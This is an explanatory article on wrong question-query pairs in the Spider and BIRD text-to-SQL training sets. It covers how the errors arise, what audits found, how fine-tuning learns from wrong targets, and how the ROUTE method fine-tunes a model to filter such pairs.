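# Noisy question-query pairs in fine-tuning data: filtering by a fine-tuned model, and the link to hallucination

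## What question-query pairs, noise and hallucination mean

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in everyday language into a query in SQL (Structured Query Language), the standard language of relational databases, which store data in linked tables. It helps the many people who need answers from these databases but cannot write SQL. A text-to-SQL system generates the query from the question and the schema (the database's tables and columns and the links between them). The database then runs the query and returns the answer. *Next-Generation Database Interfaces* (2024), a survey of the field, covers systems that use a large language model for this task.

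Such a model has already learned some SQL in its initial training. Developers often train it further on question-query pairs, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each pair consists of a question about a particular database and the query that should answer it. The query that the dataset supplies is called the gold query, even when it is wrong. A pair is noisy if its gold query does not answer its question.

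In *ROUTE*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a model to find the noisy pairs in its own training set. They justified this by saying that noise is a primary factor in language models' hallucinations, but cited no evidence for the claim. They call the step noisy correspondence filtering; "self-discrimination filtering" is a descriptive label, not their term.

### A small database and a wrong pair

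One database in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset, holds records on a software company's customers and the places where they live. A cut-down version, with invented figures, needs only two tables. The first, `Demog`, has one row per place:

| GEOID | INHABITANTS_K | INCOME_K |
|---|---|---|
| 238 | 41.2 | 2310 |
| 239 | 18.6 | 1975 |
| 240 | 25.7 | 2640 |

The second, `Customers`, has one row per person:

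| ID | SEX | GEOID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | 238 |
| 2 | Female | 239 |
| 3 | Male | 240 |
| 4 | Male | 240 |

Suppose someone asks how many male customers live in places with more than 20,000 inhabitants. A correct query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(Customers.ID)
FROM Customers JOIN Demog ON Customers.GEOID = Demog.GEOID
WHERE Customers.SEX = 'Male' AND Demog.INHABITANTS_K > 20
```

`SELECT` names what to return, `JOIN` connects the two tables through the column they share, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet the conditions. The answer is 3. To get this answer, the model has to match "inhabitants" to the right column and recognize that the column is in thousands, so 20,000 becomes 20. Researchers call matching words to tables and columns schema linking. The model also has to get the logic right by choosing which rows to join, filter, group or count.

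The BIRD training set contains the following pair about the same database. The question is "What is the number of inhabitants and income of geographic identifier 239?" and the gold query is:

```sql
SELECT INHABITANTS_K FROM Demog WHERE GEOID = 239
```

This query returns 18.6 but leaves out the income. It is valid SQL and produces a sensible number, so the database raises no error that would expose the mistake. Qin and colleagues give the pair as an example of noise, along with a corrected query that selects `INHABITANTS_K, INCOME_K`.

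"Noise" has a second meaning in this literature. The BIRD researchers call database values noisy when they are untidy, such as salaries stored as text with a currency sign in front. A database can have many noisy values even if every question-query pair about it is correct. In the identifier 239 pair, by contrast, the data are in order but the query is wrong.

### Spider and BIRD

Qin and colleagues combined the training sets of two datasets, and most research on noisy pairs uses one or both of them. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 11 computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing and reviewing 10,181 questions with their queries. The databases in the training set do not appear in the test set, so a model has to read schemas it has not seen and cannot succeed by memorising tables from training.

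*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRD, a dataset built from larger and messier databases, most from public data platforms. Many BIRD questions come with a written hint, called evidence. For example, one hint for a basketball database explains that the value `C` in the position column means "center".

| | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 7,000 | 9,428 |
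| Development pairs | 1,034 | 1,534 |
| Test pairs | 2,147 | 1,789 |
| Databases | 200 | 95 |
| Average tables per database | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Average rows per database | about 2,000 | about 549,000 |

Researchers fit the model on the training pairs and usually compare methods on the development pairs, which the model does not see in training.

For Spider, a second annotator checked each query, native English speakers checked the questions, and the most experienced annotator did a final review. For BIRD, two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts resolved cases where the two queries returned different results. Later audits still found many noisy pairs.

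The BIRD team has since published replacements. Its collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, birdsql's *BIRD-SQL*, includes a filtered training set of about 6,600 pairs and a new development set dated 6 November 2025. *BIRD Obfuscation*, a question set derived from BIRD, treats the new development set as the official corrected version. Qin and colleagues used the original 9,428 training pairs, before either replacement was released.

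### Execution accuracy

The usual measure of success is execution accuracy, the share of test questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the gold query. Li and colleagues define it for $N$ questions as

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$$

where $V_n$ is the result of the gold query, $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the model's query, and the indicator is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Comparing results is more forgiving than comparing the text of the queries, because two people can write the same request in quite different SQL.

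However, the measure treats the gold query as correct. If the pair with identifier 239 were in a test set, a model that returned both inhabitants and income would score 0 on it, and a model that left out the income would score 1. An experiment that cleans only the training set removes noise that distorts what the model learns, but any errors in the development set still distort the measured result.

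### What fine-tuning does with a wrong target

A language model writes a query one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ (the schema, the question and any hint) and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole query is the product of the probabilities at each step, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. SFT adjusts the model's parameters to make that sum as large as possible, on average over the training pairs. Qin and colleagues write the objective as

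$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\right]$$

where $y$ is the target, here the gold query, and $T$ is its length in tokens. The formula contains no execution result and no term for whether $y$ answers the question. If the gold query is wrong, the objective is highest when the model reproduces the wrong query with certainty.

In the pair with identifier 239, for example, the correct query has a comma after `SELECT INHABITANTS_K` because a second column follows, but the gold query has `FROM`. This example counts each column name and each comma as one token. If the model gives the comma a probability of 0.7 and `FROM` a probability of 0.2 before training on this pair, the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target token, is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. With the corrected query as the target, it would be −log 0.7, or about 0.36.

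Training lowers the loss by shifting the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. It pushes the target token's score up in proportion to 1 minus that token's current probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. So the noisy pair pushes `FROM` up by 0.8 units and the comma down by 0.7, while the corrected pair would have pushed the comma up by only 0.3 and `FROM` down by 0.2. The wrong target has the larger effect in this example because the model already gave the comma a probability of 0.7, which left little for a correct target to change.

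Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reach the same point from another direction. They rewrite the SFT gradient in the terms of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each. In that form, SFT corresponds to a reward of

$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y = y^{\star}]$$

where $y^{\star}$ is the stored target. An output earns 1 if it matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise. For identifier 239, the query that drops the income earns 1 and the correct query earns 0. A correct gold query has its own version of the problem, since a differently written query with the same result also earns 0. This may be one reason why the Spider annotators agreed to use the same pattern wherever several equivalent queries would do. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) derives much the same result token by token: SFT gives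 each token of the target the same positive credit.

Wu and colleagues also argue that SFT makes disproportionately large updates when the model assigns the target a low probability, which fits the arithmetic above. But their experiments compare training methods on mathematics, code and multimodal tasks, and don't test the effect of wrong labels.

One bad pair will not necessarily teach a model to drop columns. The model trains on thousands of pairs, and the same BIRD database has other questions that ask for two things and whose gold queries do return two columns, which counteract the bad one. The harm depends on how common the noise is and whether the errors share a pattern, neither of which can be determined from the loss function alone.

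### Hallucination in free text and in SQL

In free text, a hallucination is a statement that neither the input nor the facts support. For example, a model hallucinates when it makes up a population figure for a town. *OpenSearch-SQL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists irrelevant content, incorrect facts and logical errors as the forms of hallucination.

When asked for the population of a place, a text-to-SQL model writes a query, and the figure comes from the database. The model can invent parts of the query, such as a column that does not exist, a link between tables that makes no sense, or a filter value that the data never use. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes these made-up references to the database from made-up facts. Checking for a factual hallucination requires knowledge of the world, whereas many SQL hallucinations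 can be found by comparing the query with the schema and the question.

*Before Generation, Align it!* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard classification of SQL hallucinations. Schema-based hallucinations arise when the model matches the question to tables, columns and values, and logic-based ones arise when it composes the query. Each kind has three subtypes.

| Kind | Subtype | Example |
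|---|---|---|
| Schema-based | Schema contradiction | The query reads a card set's language from a table that does not hold it |
| Schema-based | Attribute overanalysis | Asked which player is tallest, the query returns the name and also the height |
| Schema-based | Value misrepresentation | The query filters on `'M'` where the database stores `'Male'` |
| Logic-based | Join redundancy | The query joins a table that the question does not need |
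| Logic-based | Clause abuse | The query adds a `GROUP BY` that disturbs the result |
| Logic-based | Mathematical delusion | The query calls an imagined function, `DIVIDE`, to work out a percentage |

Qu and colleagues studied only models that work from a prompt, without fine-tuning, so the hallucinations they catalogued arose without fine-tuning on noisy pairs.

### Wrong without being hallucinated

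Here are four queries that a model might write for the question with identifier 239, each run on the small database above and scored against the corrected gold query.

| Model's query | Result | Hallucination? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT INHABITANTS_K, INCOME_K FROM Demog WHERE GEOID = 239` | 18.6, 1975 | No | 1 |
| `SELECT INHABITANTS_K FROM Demog WHERE GEOID = 239` | 18.6 | No | 0 |
| `SELECT INHABITANTS_K, AVG_WAGE FROM Demog WHERE GEOID = 239` | Error | Yes, an invented column | 0 |
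| `SELECT D.INHABITANTS_K, D.INCOME_K FROM Demog D JOIN Customers C ON D.GEOID = C.GEOID WHERE D.GEOID = 239` | 18.6, 1975 | Yes, a redundant join | 1 |

The query that omits the income is wrong, but everything in it exists and the filter is right. None of Qu and colleagues' six hallucination subtypes covers a missing column; the nearest, attribute overanalysis, covers an extra one. The query with `AVG_WAGE` is wrong because the model made something up. Both queries score 0 on execution accuracy. The query with the needless join scores 1, because exactly one customer lives in place 239 and the join leaves the result unchanged. Qu and colleagues note that a query with a redundant join can return the right result and then be counted as correct. Execution accuracy can therefore rise while the number of hallucinations falls, stays the same, or even rises.

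The "No" beside the second query depends on a narrow definition of hallucination, which covers only invented or wrongly chosen schema elements and query logic with no basis in the question. Qu and colleagues also describe hallucination more loosely, as a query that contradicts the information or intent in the question, the schema or the rules of SQL. That description could be stretched to cover a missing column. Xie and colleagues use a broader definition that includes typing errors, syntax errors and failures to follow the prompt. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for the data-software company Cube, use the broadest and count any confident wrong answer as a hallucination.

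The definition of hallucination matters for the claim in *ROUTE*. Under the broadest definition, nearly every wrong query that runs is a hallucination, so a filter that raises accuracy reduces hallucination almost by definition. Under the narrow one, a filter could stop a model from dropping columns without reducing how often it invents them, and only a separate count of hallucinations would show this.

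## How wrong pairs get into training sets

People wrote the pairs in Spider and BIRD. A BIRD annotator works from a question, a hint and a written description of the database, so a gold query can be wrong because the annotator made a mistake or because the question, hint or description was wrong.

### Misread questions and misread data

Some mistakes are visible from the question and the query alone. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes a BIRD training question about users whose tweets got more than 1,000 likes, but the gold query keeps every tweet with more than 10 likes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports questions about values strictly between two limits, where the annotators used `BETWEEN`, an SQL operator that includes the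 limits.

Other mistakes come from misunderstanding what the tables hold. In BIRD's banking database, the client and account tables both record a district. Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, found a gold query that joins the two tables by district. If a district has three clients with one account each, that join produces nine client-account combinations, six of them false. In a database of forum posts, one table records each post's owner and another records its editors. Jin and Zhu list six questions about a post's owner whose gold queries look up the editors.

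Repeated rows cause a less obvious mistake. Suppose someone asks the small customer database how many places have male customers, and the annotator writes:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(Demog.GEOID)
FROM Demog JOIN Customers ON Demog.GEOID = Customers.GEOID
WHERE Customers.SEX = 'Male'
```

The query returns 3, but the correct answer is 2. Place 240 has two male customers, so it appears twice after the join. `COUNT(DISTINCT Demog.GEOID)` would count it once. The missing `DISTINCT` turns up in nearly every audit of BIRD.

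Zhu and Choi also corrected gold queries that mishandle missing data, such as one that computes the range of basketball players' body mass index without excluding players who have no recorded weight or height. They corrected others that ignore ties. For a question asking for the movies with the most ratings, the annotator sorted the movies and kept only the top row, which drops any others tied for first place.

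### Ambiguous questions and wrong hints

Sometimes the annotator's SQL is sound but the question is ambiguous. One question about a medical database asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", but two tables have a diagnosis column, and neither the question nor the hint indicates which one to use. The gold query for such a question answers one reasonable reading, but because the prompt doesn't indicate that reading, fine-tuning on the pair can only teach the model to guess as the annotator did.

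A question can also have no answer in the database. Wretblad and colleagues found one that asks for the youngest clients with the highest average salary, although the bank's database has no salaries for individual clients. Every pair needs a gold query, so the annotator has to use a column that holds something else. The resulting query resembles what Qu and colleagues call a schema-based hallucination, except that a person wrote it and the model is trained to reproduce it. Such pairs are uncommon, however. Zhu and Choi discarded only 1.5% of their training pairs as unanswerable.

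Hints can introduce mistakes about the subject matter. One BIRD hint equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten, so the gold query counts kindergarten children too. Another hint gives "> 200" for a question that asks for at least 200. Several medical questions come with a formula that calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which gives an age one year too high for anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. In pairs like these, the gold query follows the hint rather than the question. A model trained on them learns to follow hints, which is useful when the hints are right, so these pairs may do less damage than a query that contradicts everything in its prompt.

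### Pairs that a model wrote

Expert annotation is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write extra pairs. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *DCMM-SQL*. In the first, a model received an existing query and the relevant tables, explained the query, and condensed the explanation into a one-sentence question. In the second, a model received only the tables and wrote both the question and the query.

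When the model writes only the question, the query is usually valid SQL, but the question may leave out or add a condition. For example, a model might write "How many male customers are there?" for the query for male customers in places with more than 20,000 inhabitants. When the model writes the query too, it can make any of the mistakes text-to-SQL models make in use, such as writing `INHABITANTS_K > 20000` when the column is in thousands. Xie, Ye and colleagues therefore checked their synthetic pairs in several ways, including by prompting multiple language models and by using a model fine-tuned to judge whether the question and query match.

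They also used a model to write new queries for human questions. They replaced the gold query with the model's query if the checker accepted the model's and rejected the original. This repairs noisy pairs, but it also creates new ones when the checker is wrong.

In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained on synthetic pairs whose databases were originally empty. They had GPT-4o repeatedly generate rows for the tables until the gold query returned a result. Adding these pairs to the BIRD and Spider training data lowered execution accuracy on BIRD's development set from 64.9% to 64.6%. They then kept only the pairs for which their best model reproduced the gold query's result in at least one of ten attempts, and accuracy rose to 66.5%. The initial drop is too small to show that the unfiltered pairs did harm. The gain after filtering suggests that the discarded pairs were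 of little use, though some may have been too hard for the model rather than wrong.

Pairs can also come from the logs of a deterministic compiler, a program that uses fixed rules to turn a structured request into SQL. In these pairs, neither an annotator nor a language model writes the query.

### Why running the query catches so little

The easiest check on a pair is to run its gold query. This finds syntax errors and references to things that do not exist. Zhu and Choi cite a query in the BIRD training set for the five products ordered in the largest quantities, which sorts by `UnitsInStock`, a column that the products table does not have. But the queries with the wrong threshold, the wrong join, the wrong table or the missing `DISTINCT` all run without an error, because the database checks only whether it can execute a query and has no access to the question.

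A stricter check also rejects queries that return nothing. Yao and colleagues found that many gold queries in the BIRD and Spider training sets return empty results. They dropped these queries and any that took more than five seconds, which removed about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training pairs and about 1,700 of Spider's 8,659. (Spider's total includes pairs from older datasets that its creators released alongside their own 7,000.) Yao and colleagues do not say how many of the dropped queries were slow rather than empty.

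An empty result suggests that a query is wrong but doesn't prove it. The query often filters on a value the database never stores, but a correct query for customers in a town without customers also returns nothing. Yao and colleagues dropped pairs with empty results for a separate reason. They trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded any query whose result matched the gold result, so if the gold result is empty, a meaningless query that always returns nothing earns the full reward.

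The check for empty results also has a large gap. The query that filters on `INHABITANTS_K > 20000` and counts the customers finds no rows, but it returns the number 0, so its result isn't empty. Every question that begins with "how many" can get past the check in this way.

*Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) gives some idea of how many doubtful pairs remain after both checks. It started with the 2,258 BIRD training pairs that involve two or three tables and whose gold queries ran and returned something. A language model then judged whether each query matched its question, and approved 1,024 pairs (45.4%). It was told to answer yes only when confident, so the other 1,234 include some correct pairs. It was also given the column names but not the data, so it could have approved queries that misread the data.

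Even comparing a query's result with a correct one can fail to reveal that the query is wrong. Jin and Zhu describe a gold query that looks for the slowest lap in a race by sorting lap times stored as text. Sorted this way, 11 minutes comes before 2 minutes because the character 1 comes before 2. The mistake had no effect on the original data, and the auditors had to insert an eleven-minute lap to expose it. During one of Zhu and Choi's training runs, a formal verification tool found that 32.8% of the queries that returned the gold result were not equivalent to the gold query.

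### Audits of the development sets

Most counts of wrong pairs come from development sets rather than training sets. The BIRD team used the same annotation process for both, so a high error rate in its development set is a reason to expect errors in its training set, but doesn't show how many there are.

According to *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the BIRD team checked every case in its development set in September 2023 and fixed all the errors it found, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%.

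In February 2024 Wretblad and colleagues published the first detailed outside audit. Two of them independently reviewed all 106 development pairs about the banking database and found problems in 52, or 49%. That count includes spelling mistakes, awkward grammar and wrong capitalization in the questions, as well as noisy pairs. They judged 22 of the gold queries, about 21%, to be wrong. They then reviewed 20 pairs from each of four other databases and found between 1 and 8 wrong gold queries in each. These samples are too small to give a precise rate for any one database, since 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to over 60%, but they show that the problem was not confined to banking.

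Jin and Zhu published a larger audit in January 2026. It covers 498 pairs from BIRD Mini-Dev, which the BIRD team selected from its development set and released in June 2024 as "high-quality examples". It also covers the 121 pairs with public gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and much harder dataset than the original Spider.

The audit began with an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote small test queries for each pair, ran them on the database, used the results to decide what to test next, and reported possible errors. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every reported error, and all four discussed any disagreement. Finally, they looked for the same kinds of error in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty examples that experts at the data company Arcwise had already identified.

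The researchers found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%). The agent had flagged 274 of the BIRD examples, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228 of those. They sorted the errors into four patterns, and an example can show more than one.

| Pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query does not match the question's logic | 77 | 37 | The question asks for utility patents and the query does not filter for them |
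| Query misreads the schema or data | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows and the query does not add them up |
| Domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | The query leaves out racing drivers who finished a lap or more behind the leader |
| Question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | The question does not say which output format the scoring requires |

Some people would not count an ambiguous question as an error. Even if all 78 ambiguous BIRD examples had no other fault, 185 faulty examples would remain, or 37% of the total. Excluding the ambiguous examples from Spider 2.0-Snow in the same way leaves 58, or 48%. The researchers used the Spider 2.0 gold queries from August 2025, which the dataset's team updated two months later.

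To see how the errors affect rankings, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random examples from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them, including 41 gold queries. They then ran 16 publicly available systems on both versions. CHESS, which coordinates several language-model agents, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Other systems moved by as many as nine places in either direction. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.32 between the original and corrected rankings. The corrections clearly changed which systems looked best, but the new ranking is uncertain because each question is worth a percentage point, so a handful of questions can reorder systems with similar scores.

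*MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) presents another re-annotation, BIRD-clear. Ten graduate students with a background in databases checked all 1,534 pairs in the development set in 15 days. One student annotated each pair and another reviewed it before a final inspection. They corrected 412 pairs (27%) and classified the faults as incorrect SQL, ambiguous questions or unanswerable questions. The most common corrections were to the SQL alone.

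The rate is about half of what Jin and Zhu report for Mini-Dev, partly because the teams used different rules. Wang and colleagues did not change a gold query if the corrected version returned the same result on the existing data, even when they thought the correction was more reasonable. They also kept misleading hints, to imitate the imperfect information that a real system receives. The two teams may also disagree about what counts as an error. Jin and Zhu treat calculating age by subtracting years as an error in nine Mini-Dev examples, while Wang and colleagues instruct their own text-to-SQL system to calculate it that way.

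*NL2SQLBench* (2026), a framework for testing text-to-SQL systems, reports errors in BIRD gold queries that earlier audits had missed, including a query that returns only a card's identifier where it should return the name. The BIRD team's replacement development set of November 2025 corrects both queries and schema descriptions, according to *Memo-SQL* (2026).

### Evidence from the training sets

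Zhu and Choi provide the most direct evidence about the data that Qin and colleagues filtered. They drew about 2,500 pairs at random from BIRD's training set. An expert examined each pair against a checklist, then read an AI reviewer's report on it and drafted a correction. A second expert investigated the pair again and checked the draft. Disagreements went to a third expert, and five cases needed a joint decision. An automatic test then checked that each corrected query returned a non-empty result that differed from the original query's.

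They found at least one error in 61.1% of the pairs. They corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the hints. Because of the final test, each corrected query gives a different answer from the original. The corrected queries also tend to be longer. The average number of subqueries per gold query rose from 0.088 to 0.26, which suggests that the annotators often left out a step.

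There are two reasons to be cautious about the 61.1%. First, it depends on a strict standard that counts a query as wrong if it ignores ties. The BIRD team announced in July 2023 that it would accept queries with or without tied results, so some of the errors Zhu and Choi counted are queries that the dataset's creators consider valid. Second, the same four University of Illinois researchers wrote both this paper and the January audit of Mini-Dev, so the two highest estimates for BIRD are not independent. Still, noise in the training set would be rare only if the strict standard accounted for most of the corrections.

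Automatic methods find far fewer errors than expert audits do. The repair pipeline of Xie, Ye and colleagues replaced 143 gold queries in BIRD's training set, about 1.5%, and 95 in Spider's. It could replace a query only where its own model had produced one that the checker preferred, so these counts exclude errors it could not fix. Of the errors that Zhu and Choi's AI reviewer reported, 90.6% were real, but it found only 24.5% of all errors. Spider's training set has had no expert audit comparable to Zhu and Choi's, and the rate for Spider 2.0-Snow can't be used to estimate its error rate because the databases and queries are different.

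The BIRD team has also filtered its training data. The filteredTraining set in birdsql's collection, last updated in September 2025, leaves out roughly 2,800 of the original 9,428 pairs, or 30%. The team does not explain there how it chose which pairs to remove. *BIRD Obfuscation* reports removing 2,739 questions with the help of the official releases, but that figure combines training and development questions, so it isn't the BIRD team's count.

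If Zhu and Choi's error rate for gold queries holds across the whole training set, about 4,900 of the original pairs have a wrong query by their standard. Even if every pair the BIRD team dropped was among them, about 2,100 would remain, nearly a third of the filtered set, unless the team also corrected pairs it kept.

### Errors that a model can learn as a rule

A total error rate does not determine how much a model will suffer, because mistakes that differ from one another partly cancel out. Suppose many training pairs call for the same decision, such as whether to write `DISTINCT` when counting after a join, and a share $q_k$ of the gold queries take option $k$. If the model gives option $k$ the probability $p_k$, its average loss on that decision is

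$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

This is smallest when each $p_k$ equals $q_k$, so fine-tuning pushes the model toward the proportions in the data. When the model then writes a query, it usually picks the most probable option.

Two training sets can have different effects on a model even if 60% of the gold queries in each get such a decision wrong. In the first, the annotators made 12 different mistakes, each in 5% of the pairs. The model gives the correct option a probability of 40%, far more than any single mistake, and picks it every time. In the second, all the annotators made the same mistake, so the model gives that mistake a probability of 60% and makes it every time. Random errors lower the model's confidence in the right answer, but systematic errors can also make it choose a wrong one. This calculation is simplified because a large model can also memorize individual pairs or distinguish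 situations that the example treats as the same.

BIRD has many systematic errors. Its database on schools in California has a column, `rtype`, that separates schools from school districts. The annotators marked this column as "unuseful" in the schema description, and Jin and Zhu list five questions about schools whose gold queries omit it. One wrong note therefore led to several wrong pairs. The six queries that confuse a post's editor with its owner also share a single error, as do the nine with the inexact age formula. Because errors recur in this way, the researchers searched each database during their audit for repeats of errors they had already confirmed.

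There is some evidence that models pick up these habits. Zhu and Choi gave 30 problems that require `DISTINCT` to a model trained on uncorrected BIRD data, and it used the keyword correctly in 5. They conclude that the model learned the omission from the annotators. This result alone doesn't prove that, because a model might fail to use `DISTINCT` correctly without such training. The model was also trained with reinforcement learning rather than SFT.

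One system in Jin and Zhu's comparison, CodeS-15B, did use SFT. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections, while most systems improved. On two of the questions it lost, it had left out `DISTINCT`, as the annotators had, and so had matched the faulty gold query. CHESS answered both correctly but was originally marked wrong. CodeS-15B's omissions are what one would expect if it had learned the annotators' habit, though two questions are only an illustration.

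The results on BIRD-clear fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues' system, which relies on prompts and has no training on BIRD, had an accuracy of 44.7% on the 412 pairs before correction and 65.8% after. A 7-billion-parameter model from Yao and colleagues, trained partly on BIRD pairs, improved only from 42.0% to 43.9%. That model may have learned the annotators' habits, or it may be weaker on difficult questions. Wang and colleagues also made the corrections themselves, and their reading of the questions could favor their own system.

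## How a fine-tuned model is made into a discriminator

Running a gold query does not show whether it answers the question, so a stronger check has to compare the query with the question. The easiest way is to ask a language model. *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025), a system for generating training pairs, prompts a model to judge whether each question and query express the same intent, and keeps only the pairs that pass. Qin and colleagues worked with small open models, which they considered inaccurate at such tasks without specialized training, so they fine-tuned one to judge the pairs.

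This takes examples of right and wrong queries, but nobody had marked which gold queries in the two training sets were wrong. Qin and colleagues treated every gold query as right and manufactured the wrong ones. They used Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B, open language models from Alibaba and Meta with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. As an algorithm, the procedure is:

```text
Input: 16,428 pairs from the Spider and BIRD training sets

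1. Store every gold query as a positive example.
2. Have Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B answer every question.
   If a query's result differs from the gold result, store the
   query as a negative example, with the gold query as its correction.
3. Insert errors into gold queries and store the damaged
   queries as further negative examples.
4. Fine-tune Llama3-8B on all the examples.
5. Run the fine-tuned model on every original pair and
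   delete the pairs it rejects.

Output: 15,530 pairs (898 deleted)
```

### What the model reads and writes

Qin and colleagues write a training pair as $(d_i, q_i, s_i)$, where $d_i$ is the database, $q_i$ the question with any hint, and $s_i$ the gold query. A function $\sigma_n$ turns a database, a question and a query into a prompt. The positive and negative examples are

$$\langle \sigma_n(d_i,q_i,s_i),\ A_{\text{pos}}\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle \sigma_n(d_i,q_i,s_i'),\ A_{\text{neg}}(s_i)\rangle$$

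where $s_i'$ is a query presumed wrong. $A_{\text{pos}}$ is always the same sentence: "The execution results of the SQL query can correctly answer the question." $A_{\text{neg}}(s_i)$ has "cannot" in place of "can" and then gives $s_i$ as the correct query. The two answers are identical up to that word, so the verdict depends on which of the two words the model finds more probable. The rest of a negative answer is practice in writing SQL.

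The procedure outputs a verdict rather than a score, so it has no threshold to adjust to make it stricter or more lenient, unlike the scoring model that *FALCON* (2026) uses to filter synthetic pairs.

The prompt contains an instruction, the definitions of the database tables, a few sample rows from each table, the question, the hint if BIRD supplies one, and the query. For the pair about geographic identifier 239, it includes the definitions of `Demog` and `Customers`, sample rows from both, the question about inhabitants and income, and the gold query, which selects only `INHABITANTS_K`. The query leaves out income, but Step 1 still attaches the positive answer to this prompt, so the example is mislabeled.

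The model is instructed to judge whether the query's execution results answer the question, but the prompt does not include those results, so the model has to work out from the SQL what the query would return. LEVER, a system that *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) describes, instead trains its verifier on the question, the program and the program's results. For identifier 239, seeing that the query returns only 18.6 when the question asks for two quantities would be a strong clue. The results would help less with a query that uses the wrong threshold and returns a plausible count.

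The prompt also leaves out any error message from the database. Qin and colleagues use a similar prompt for correcting queries, which has a space for such messages. They removed that space from the filtering prompt so that the model would not focus "only on the wrong pattern instead of the discriminative pattern". They don't elaborate, but the messages would presumably have given the model a shortcut. Gold queries nearly always run, while many manufactured queries fail because of a misspelled column or a missing parenthesis. With error messages in the prompts, the model could get many training examples right by answering "cannot" whenever there was a message and "can" otherwise. In step 5, where almost every query runs, that rule would approve almost every pair, including the one about identifier 239.

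### Where the wrong queries come from

In step 2, the two models answer zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt, and make many mistakes. Llama3-8B's zero-shot execution accuracy is 69.3% on Spider's development set and 32.1% on BIRD's. At the same rates on the training pairs, it would produce about 8,500 negative examples, three quarters of them from BIRD.

Many of these mistakes are the kind a discriminator needs to learn to recognize. For example, a query that filters on `INHABITANTS_K > 20000` runs without an error but counts 0 male customers instead of 3, so it becomes a negative example. Two models also make a wider range of mistakes than one. *SQLCritic* (2025), which trains a model to criticize queries clause by clause, takes its wrong queries from two generators for the same reason.

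However, the comparison is unreliable when the gold query is wrong. Suppose Qwen2-7B answers the question about identifier 239 correctly and selects both columns. Its result differs from the gold result, so step 2 stores the correct query as a negative example, with the gold query, which leaves out the income, as its correction. If Llama3-8B leaves out the income, as the annotator did, the results match and step 2 stores nothing.

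Such reversed labels could be common. By Zhu and Choi's standard, about 4,900 of BIRD's questions have wrong gold queries. If Llama3-8B answered a fifth of those questions correctly, nearly 1,000 of its roughly 6,400 negative examples from BIRD would be correct queries marked as wrong.

Step 3 adds more variety by damaging gold queries at random. Qin and colleagues use five kinds of error, shown here with invented examples from the small customer database.

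| Error | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema linking | A typo or synonym replaces a table or column name | `INHABITANTS_K` becomes `RESIDENTS_K`, which does not exist |
| Nesting | One side of a set operation, such as `UNION` or `EXCEPT`, disappears | A query for places without customers loses the part that excludes places with customers |
| JOIN | Another table or column name appears in a query with a join | The join matches `Customers.ID`, not `Customers.GEOID`, to `Demog.GEOID` |
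| GROUP BY | The query groups by another column | A count of customers by sex becomes a count by place |
| Symbol | A keyword, comma, parenthesis or function name is wrong or missing | `COUNT(Customers.ID)` becomes `MAX(Customers.ID)` |

They select an error type according to set probabilities and choose another if the query has nothing of that type to damage. The gold query for identifier 239 uses one table and has no grouping or set operation, so only schema linking and symbol errors apply. A damaged version might contain `RESIDENTS_K`. Its correction would again be the query that omits the income.

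Qin and colleagues say only that recent research suggested the five kinds of error. Four of them also appear in the error analysis in *SelECT-SQL* (2024), which adapted its categories from the work behind *DIN-SQL* (2023). Those categories describe mistakes that language models make when writing SQL, whereas the filter has to find mistakes that people made. Some mistakes are common to both, but none of the five kinds is designed to remove a requested column or a condition.

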